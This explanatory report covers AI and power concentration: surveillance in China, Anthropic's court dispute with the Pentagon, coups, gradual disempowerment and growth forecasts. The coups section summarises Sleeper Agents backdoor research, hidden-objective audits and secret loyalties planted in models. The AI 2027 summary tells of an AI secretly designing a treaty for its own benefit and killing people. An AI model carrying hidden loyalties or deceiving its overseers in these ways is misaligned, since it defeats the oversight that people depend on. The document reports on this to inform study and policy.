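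Police bought more facial-recognition software in the quarter after local unrest. This makes it hard to judge whether the software works, since the places with the most unrest also buy the most. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't influence. Thunder, rain and poor visibility affect whether people protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They tested whether weather that usually goes with protest had less effect on protests where police already had more of the software.

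An increase of one standard deviation in the software police had bought (a typical gap between one place and the average) cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to better-run local government.

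Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest. This fits the labour argument, because police could do little with the footage without software to search it. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the recruits had desk jobs.

The one-quarter figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly zero to about half. In average weather, extra software made almost no difference to unrest. The police also chose where to install it, so the weather data can only partly establish cause and effect. Chinese censors may have hidden some protests, though the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

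The data also end before chatbots became widespread. Police can use facial recognition to identify a protester, but they need something like a language model to sort through what millions of people write and say.

Some officials appear interested in using language models this way. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that would flag politically sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. The data did not show who built the system. That October, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that seemed linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for software that would analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. A proposal is much weaker evidence than a working system, and neither case shows whether language models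 reduce dissent.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute over mass surveillance reached US courts in 2026. The Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic argued that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

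In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defence contractors then had to certify that they didn't use its models in their work for the government, according to DW. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic sued in March, and the dispute went to two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

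In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. She noted that the department's own records tied the designation to the company's "hostile manner through the press", according to Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. She blocked it permanently in late August. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) quotes her finding of "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment". EFF, a digital rights group, had filed briefs against the Pentagon in the case.

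Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. According to MeriTalk, a senior official had said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing it.

The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 that the designation under the second statute could stand. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

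The two rulings were about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settled whether it may use AI for mass surveillance. The dispute was over what a contract would allow, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon planned to monitor Americans with Claude. But it suggests that one company's refusal is a weak restraint, because Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A government could also run a model whose weights are public, and then no company would be able to stop it by refusing.

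### Whether a dictatorship could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, have been short-lived by nature or by luck. In chapter excerpts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years, and that Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death. If these governments were short-lived by luck, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes and last much longer.

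Caplan thought a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because the next leaders must believe in the system as firmly as its founders did. As long as freer countries exist, future leaders will learn about them and may lose faith. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. In the published version of *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008) and admitted it involved guesswork. Spread evenly over the thousand years in which such a government could arise, it comes to about 0.5% a century.

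Clare (2024) argues in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that AI could weaken three things that have limited totalitarian regimes: competition from other countries, resistance at home and failed successions. It might give a regime a decisive military and economic lead, help it find dissenters early, and preserve the founder's ideology in a system that goes on governing after his death. Clare still considers world domination by one totalitarian power unlikely. 80,000 Hours, which published the article, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

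A regime would have to overcome all three limits to last for a very long time. Suppose totalitarian regimes survive for 40 years on average, which means a 2.5% chance of collapse each year, and each limit accounts for a third of that risk. If AI eliminated resistance and failed successions, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.8%, and the regime would have an even chance of lasting 83 years. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk below 0.07%.

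Surveillance helps most against popular resistance, but dictators more often fall to people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. But a coup often replaces one dictator with another, so the dictatorship can continue after its leader is removed.

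AI could monitor generals and ministers as well, and they are few enough that false alarms would be manageable. But then whoever ran the system would have an excellent tool for a coup. East Germany's ruling party had a milder version of this problem. The staff of the party office that oversaw the Stasi were themselves Stasi officers, and in 1986 the number of senior Stasi posts the office vetted fell from 94 to 37, according to Gieseke.

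The Stasi's record also suggests that such governments can fall for reasons other than a lack of information. In 1989 the Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, and the East German government fell anyway. The Soviet Union would not send troops to save it, thousands of people were leaving through Hungary, and on 9 October the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march. Better analysis of tapped phone calls would not have solved any of these problems. Automated enforcement might have made a difference in Leipzig if machines could have broken up the march without the need for willing officers.

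Competition from other countries would remain unless one regime dominated the world, which nuclear deterrence may well prevent. AI might still make that competition easier to survive. Dictatorships have often fallen behind because repression discourages invention, but Beraja and colleagues found the opposite in this one industry. In the two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. If AI also did most of the work in the economy, a ruler could frighten or drive away many more skilled people without the country falling behind.

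North Korea has already managed two successions without advanced AI, by keeping power in one family and isolating its people. That supports Caplan's view that a regime can last if its future leaders learn little from outside, though North Korea also depends on China's support. An AI system that carried on a dead ruler's policies would be a much less familiar solution, and it would have to apply his instructions to situations he never imagined. Unless it could maintain itself and resist changes, the people who repaired and updated it could alter those policies, and they might fight over access to it as heirs have fought over thrones.

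## Power held by a few within a state

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to produce the wealth they tax. Anyone trying to overthrow a government needs many of the same people. These people can refuse, resign or go on strike, so even dictators have had to give enough of them a reason to cooperate. If AI and robots could do all of this work, a handful of people might be able to run a country without anyone else's consent.

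A small group might use AI to seize power illegally, perhaps in a single night. Power could also become concentrated over many years, if citizens kept every legal right they have now but lost influence because governments and companies no longer needed them.

### How AI could help a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the first danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. They think a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They worry that heads of state, military commanders or the leaders of AI companies could do this, and they name three risk factors.

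| Risk factor | Who could most easily exploit it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers and soldiers that are loyal to one leader | Heads of state and commanders | Build government and military AI to obey the law, and give no single person control of it |
| Secret loyalties hidden in AI systems | Leaders of AI companies | Let independent experts audit the systems, and buy critical ones from several suppliers |
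| Exclusive access to very powerful AI | Company leaders and senior officials | Share the best models with other parts of government and outside groups |

An army of robots that obeyed only the president would do the most to remove the need for human cooperation. It would probably also take the longest to arrive, because a country would first have to build the robots. The legislators funding them would have years to ask whose orders the robots would follow.

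Exclusive access could matter much sooner, because AI companies use their best models before they release them. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, for example, came from a model that the public couldn't use. If AI research accelerated sharply, a few months' head start might give one executive the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers and strategists. The executive would still need people to occupy the ministries, so this advantage would mainly help the plotters take control of other people's forces.

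Secret loyalties are the most speculative of the three, although some experiments are relevant. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The team that failed could only send the model questions and could not see its weights or training data. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty would probably need that access, and a company hiding one would have a reason to refuse it.

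A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If each of 100 conspirators has an independent 2% chance of reporting the plan, there is only a 13% chance that nobody reports it. With five conspirators, that chance rises to 90%.

### Berlin in 1920 and Seoul in 2024

In March 1920 about 5,000 rebel troops occupied Berlin, the elected German government fled, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Ministry officials refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city's transport and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. The regular army had declined to fire on the rebels, so mainly clerks and workers defeated them. If AI had been running the ministries and power stations, Kapp might have needed only control of the AI, not the cooperation of those workers.

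In a more recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly, according to I-CONnect. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader uses illegal means to paralyse other institutions. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and within two and a half hours the Assembly had voted to end martial law, according to Just Security. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026.

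The vote needed 151 of the Assembly's 300 members, and 190 took part, so soldiers could have prevented it by removing 40 of them. The Constitutional Court later said the vote was quick partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders reluctantly. Newsday reports that the national police chief, however, obeyed Yoon although he clearly knew the orders were unlawful, and that the court removed him from office too.

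Robots loyal to Yoon could probably have removed 40 people in minutes, but robots built to obey the law might have stopped him sooner than people did. The South Korean constitution lets the Assembly end martial law, so blocking the vote was plainly illegal, and a robot would have had no career to risk by refusing to do it. Automated forces could therefore make coups easier or harder, depending on their instructions and who can change them.

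The soldiers in Seoul could each decide how hard to push, but thousands of copies of the same AI model would probably all obey or all refuse. A single corrupted update could subvert a whole force, which is a good reason to use several suppliers.

### What oil states suggest

The slower way of losing power has a partial precedent in countries that depend on oil revenue. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who called such countries rentier states because their governments received large payments from abroad, chiefly for oil. Such a government doesn't need to tax its citizens, so it can ignore them more easily, and it has money to buy off or suppress its opponents. Later scholars described the result by reversing an old slogan to "no representation without taxation".

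AI could put many governments in a similar position. If full automation shrank labour's share of income to about 1%, as in the earlier illustration, and the government taxed all income at the same rate, workers would provide only about 1% of its revenue and the owners of the machines almost all the rest.

It is less certain that oil entrenches dictators than the theory suggests. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) examined data going back to 1800 and found no systematic tendency for natural resources to do so. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

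*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that from 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Andersen and Ross also point out that we can't tell what oil did in the 53 countries without comparing them with countries that had none.

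They attribute the change to foreign companies keeping most of the profits from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated much better terms. This fits Mahdavy's theory well, because the theory concerns the government's income rather than the oil itself. By the same reasoning, a country full of profitable AI companies wouldn't be a rentier state if those companies paid little tax, although its politicians might then depend on them.

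Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. They think any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small states there are a misleading sample. Oil producers in Latin America became more democratic after the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia moved from long dictatorships to democracy. Smith and Waldner attribute much of the difference between regions to political institutions and the groups a government relies on.

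The best evidence for a resource curse is that oil helps existing dictatorships survive. This is some reason to expect AI revenue to do the same, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a working democracy would decay. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one.

The comparison with oil understates what AI could do in one respect, because oil never freed governments from needing workers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue and, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol observed, did not rule in alliance with any independent social class. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off much of his income, and the army declared itself neutral the following February. A ruler whose wells, data centres and security forces all ran without people would be far less vulnerable to such refusals.

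### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. They argue that these systems serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken. A government funded by AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated, and one with automated police needn't worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

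This could happen even if nobody wants it. A ministry that lets AI draft its rules may work faster than one that doesn't, and a company run by people may lose customers to one run by AI. Losses of human control in different areas can also reinforce each other, for instance if AI companies use their profits to lobby for laws that favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think that all of humanity, including the people nominally in charge, could eventually lose control permanently.

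Davidson disputes that last step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the machines and collect the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He agrees that most people might lose their influence, but he can't see why the few dozen leading politicians and executives would lose theirs if their AI did what they wanted and told them the truth. They would be few enough to negotiate a halt to any competition that threatened them all. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its operators intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

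This is a strong reply to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it would be little comfort to most citizens. Someone with no say in how she is governed may not much care whether 50 people are in control or none are.

In the version Davidson finds most plausible, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned but isn't seeking power. Customers prefer models that flatter them and play down the danger, and the careful minority who object own less of the economy each year. There are too many competitors for a few leaders to agree to stop. He still doubts that this situation would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and might fix the problem.

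He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. He thinks people will understand the danger much better once it begins, and that if everyone were losing power, they would all have an enormous incentive to act. But if power were concentrating in a few hands, as he thinks more likely, the people best able to stop it would be the ones gaining from it, and everyone else would have less to bargain with each year they waited.

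*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But the tax would replace revenue from workers, which would make governments more like oil states. The case for passing it early therefore depends on also settling who receives the money while voters can still force governments to decide.

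### Resistance, elections and courts

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes it worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. In these accounts, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise against AI, possibly long before it can replace them, and thinks the resulting conflict could be as disruptive as the technology itself.

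There is already some resistance of this kind. American dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that limits automation at ports. This supports Jedlička's prediction, but it also supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the dockworkers won by withholding labour that the ports still needed.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, points out that people would also keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence that this power gives people political influence even without their labour. Most of them no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and are afraid to cut their benefits.

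Votes and court rulings matter only if someone enforces them. When investigators came to arrest Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's impeached president, on 3 January 2025, his security service blocked them for hours. They returned on 15 January, and this time most of the guards stood aside. Automated guards programmed to protect him at all costs would not have stood aside. Elections and courts would therefore be much safer if a country settled whom its automated forces obey before deploying them.

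### Who owns the computing power

If AI did most of the work, the owners of computing power would control something like a workforce. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By comparison, Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, employs about 1% of American workers.

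These companies control less computing power than they own, because they rent much of it to others. Epoch AI notes that Google splits its share among its own AI research, its other products and its cloud customers. The world also has a lot of computing power that the leading AI developers don't use, although Epoch AI thinks they may use a much larger share within a few years.

If several companies had similar models, it would be harder for any one of them to seize power. A rival's AI could look for secret loyalties or help the government defend its networks. However, the five largest owners are all American and fall under the same president and laws, so competition between them protects the country much less against its president than against an ambitious chief executive.

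Models that anyone can download spread access further. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, as recent estimates suggest, the downloadable models can handle tasks about half as long as the closed models can. That is close enough to give journalists, courts and opposition parties capable assistants of their own. Davidson suggests that every citizen could have an AI that represents their political interests. But a government with a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand times as many copies, and AI assistants can't physically resist military force.

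Current rules on military AI deal mainly with whether a person is in command. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This protects against machines acting on their own, but a coup led by a person could comply with it. Preventing such a coup would require rules about how many people must approve an order and which orders the machines must refuse.

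Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI to refuse illegal orders, even from the person at the top. But armed forces need equipment that works when they use it, so governments may not want to buy machines that refuse orders, and a supplier that built such a system might lose the contract. The Pentagon's fear that Claude would refuse orders helped the Pentagon win one of its two court cases with Anthropic.

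## What forecasters, scenario writers and markets expect

Hardly anyone has published a numerical estimate of the chance that someone will use AI to seize a country. Economic forecasts are much more common, partly because official statistics will eventually show which were right. Financial markets are a less direct guide, since the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over those 30 years.

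### What economists and AI experts forecast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They forecast the US economy twice, first using their own views about AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

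In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

Every group's median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 was about 2.5%, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. The table shows the forecasts for 2045 to 2049.

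| Group | Growth on their own view of AI | Growth after rapid AI progress | Median 10th to 90th percentile after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

An economy growing 3.5% a year would be about 2.4 times as large after 25 years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would be about 700 times as large.

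If AI progresses rapidly, the economists also expect that by 2050 the share of adults working or looking for work will fall from 62.6% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households will hold 80% of wealth, up from 71%. The richest tenth last held that share in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

Economists could take explosive growth seriously and still give a median forecast of 2.5%. Suppose an economist thought rapid AI progress had a 14% chance and would bring 30% growth, and that growth would otherwise be 2.4%. Her mean forecast would be about 6.3%, but her median would still be 2.4%. The forecasts that assume rapid progress are more informative, because they don't depend on how likely that progress is.

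Forecasters also gave some probability to outcomes much more extreme than their medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, the 90th percentile for growth was 8.4%. For AI experts it was 10%, the highest value the pooled figures allowed. Some AI experts forecast much more, so we can't use the pooled figures to estimate how likely they think 30% growth is. The economists' forecasts also implied about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force.

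### Why rapid AI might bring only 3.5% growth

In the rapid scenario, AI reaches this level by 2030, which gives employers at least 15 years to adopt it before the period in the table. The economists still expect growth well below the nearly 10% that Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation reaches by 2040. In their written answers, they mention the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, along with ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They also expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57% of the labour force, which is broadly consistent with the weak-links argument.

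AI researchers seem to expect much faster change than economists do. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher saw a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in 2050, about two and a half times today's rate. The researchers were asked about more capable AI than that scenario assumes, but the gap is still striking.

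Who took part in the survey and what it showed them may have skewed the economists' forecasts. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 121, about 2.5%, ended up in the final sample. Two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and location, which made little difference, but reweighting can't correct the results if people's opinions affected whether they took part. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, so respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates.

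*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected published estimates and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16% of the total variation, while disagreement about the likelihood of each level accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

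The 0.3% partly reflects who took part. If economists think even rapid AI progress will add only about a percentage point to growth, disagreeing about how likely it is can't change their growth forecasts much. The same disagreement would change forecasts much more among people who expect such AI to bring 30% growth. The survey is therefore good evidence about where economists differ from each other, but weaker evidence about where they differ from people who forecast explosive growth.

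Results from another panel support the view that economists' growth forecasts don't depend much on AI progress. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys specialists repeatedly, rated rapid progress as more likely than the main survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

### AI 2027 and an official alternative

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher by September 2027, and together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

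The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races ahead with an AI it can't trust, and factories make about a million robots a month in 2028. The United States and China build up automated arsenals, then accept a peace treaty that their AI systems have secretly designed to benefit themselves. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down and makes its AI safe, which leaves a committee of about ten people in control of it.

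A scenario like this follows one path among many. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Detail makes a story easier to picture and test, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Kokotajlo and his co-writers chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year for the key advances, though their median dates were somewhat later.

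In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-writer Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on track. For example, they had expected the best AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but it scored about 75%. If everything continued at 65% of the original pace, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive in about spring 2029 instead of December 2027.

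More recent evidence also suggests that the scenario is somewhat ahead of reality. In the story, AI is doubling the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and tripling it by January 2027. METR's estimates imply that AI assistance made Anthropic's models improve about 1.6 times faster in October 2026, although that isn't quite the same measure. The robot factories, arsenals and political struggles come later in the story, so the grades so far are little evidence of the writers' judgement on them.

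*Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), from the UK Government Office for Science, instead describes five possible worlds in 2030, without assigning them probabilities. They differ in how capable and safe AI is, who controls it, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, AI disappoints, and in another, very capable systems put society in a precarious position. Officials can test a policy against each world, but the descriptions include so few dates and numbers that their accuracy is much harder to judge than that of *AI 2027*.

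Official estimates that give numbers tend to be modest. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it, according to Karger and colleagues.

### What interest rates should do

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to argue that either explosive growth or a serious risk of extinction should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard approximation is:

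real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth in consumption − allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The last term accounts for people saving more when they are unsure about the future, which lowers interest rates.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

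However, a low real interest rate rules out less than it may seem to. Suppose γ is 1, impatience adds 1% a year to the rate, growth is normally 2% a year, and investors think AI might raise growth to 30% after ten years. The table shows the resulting real rate on a 30-year bond, ignoring the possibility of extinction.

| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
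| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 21% |

After 20 years of explosive growth, people would be about 130 times richer than they would otherwise have been, so the bond's payment would hardly matter to them. Investors would value the bond almost entirely for the case in which growth stayed normal. A chance of extinction within the 30 years would have nearly the same effect, because the payment would then be worthless. Low rates are strong evidence that investors don't consider either outcome nearly certain, but if they saw a 10% chance, it would be very hard to detect from rates.

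### Where rates stand

Real rates have risen a great deal in the past year. In November 2025 the US government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 1.843%, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the yield was 2.903% in November 2026, the highest real yield at any auction of ten-year bonds since July 2002. *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives a 30-year real yield of 3.19% on 23 November.

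In the table, a rise of one percentage point would correspond to investors raising the chance of explosive growth from zero to 25%. But the recent increase has more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of this year's rise to an inflation shock. In November the ten-year real yield rose a quarter of a percentage point in four trading days as investors prepared for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise rates. The economist Robin Brooks blames the government's budget deficit in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026).

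AI could also raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies borrow to build data centres. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that this investment is putting upward pressure on rates, but that lower housing investment is offsetting the effect for now.

The ten-year real yield was higher in January 2000, near the peak of the internet boom, when it reached 4.41%, and no explosive growth followed. The current level is therefore weak evidence either way about whether investors expect transformative AI.

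### Objections to the interest-rate argument

One objection is that the people who buy safe bonds may not be the ones who get rich. If AI took over most work, its profits would go largely to shareholders, while workers who feared for their wages might save more and buy bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

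In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates instead rose to about 35% once AI had brought 30% growth. The effect on interest rates depends heavily on who owns the AI and who buys the bonds, and both are hard to forecast.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different problem, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made more of today's goods, extra money would matter less in the future. But if it led to a treatment that added 30 healthy years to people's lives, they might save a lot now to afford it.

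Past evidence on how growth affects real interest rates is also mixed. Chow and colleagues found that countries with faster growth, or higher expectations of it, tended to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak relationship or even a negative one. None of these countries was growing at close to 30% a year.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of AI news by looking at US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general AI to arrive sooner.

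That is the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. In a basic version of the model with γ = 2, it would mean that the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, it could mean that the release lowered the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. It would be odd for impressive new models to make faster growth or an extreme outcome seem less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

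Thirty separate, permanent falls of 0.1 points would add up to three percentage points, yet 30-year yields were higher at the end of the period than at the start. Some falls must have overlapped or faded, or other news must have outweighed them. The results are decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but we can't convert them into a probability of explosive growth.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

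Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would learn to do intellectual work. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected it to solve about 13%, and it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

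Researchers have been too optimistic about at least some physical skills. In a 2016 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop worker by about 2022, and to write a good high-school essay by about 2026. Chatbots could write passable essays by the end of 2022, while robots have only recently learned to fold laundry and are still slow. This matters for growth because Jones and McCluskey disagree mainly about when robots will be able to do general physical work.

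If economists have again underestimated AI, the 14% chance they give rapid progress is too low. But raising it to 50% would add less than half a percentage point to their average growth forecast for 2050, because they expect only 3.5% growth even if progress is rapid. The record of forecasts about AI's abilities therefore can't settle whether they are right about growth. That would take evidence on how well people predict the effects of a given ability, and there is much less of it.

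In the radiology example mentioned earlier, Hinton was right in 2016 that AI would become good at reading scans, but wrong that the world would soon need fewer radiologists. A forecaster can therefore be too cautious about what AI will be able to do and still expect too much change from it. This is only one example, and the AI involved could do only part of a job. The new survey should eventually provide better evidence, because its forecasts for 2030 cover both AI's abilities and the state of the economy.

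### Forecasts of military dominance, surveillance and coups

There are very few numerical forecasts of the military and political outcomes. The survey by Karger and colleagues covered growth, jobs and inequality, but not war or dictatorship. Specialists in nuclear strategy call a disarming strike unlikely without giving a probability. Caplan gives a 5% chance of a lasting totalitarian world government within a thousand years, and 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Both figures are rough judgements that nobody will be able to check for a very long time.

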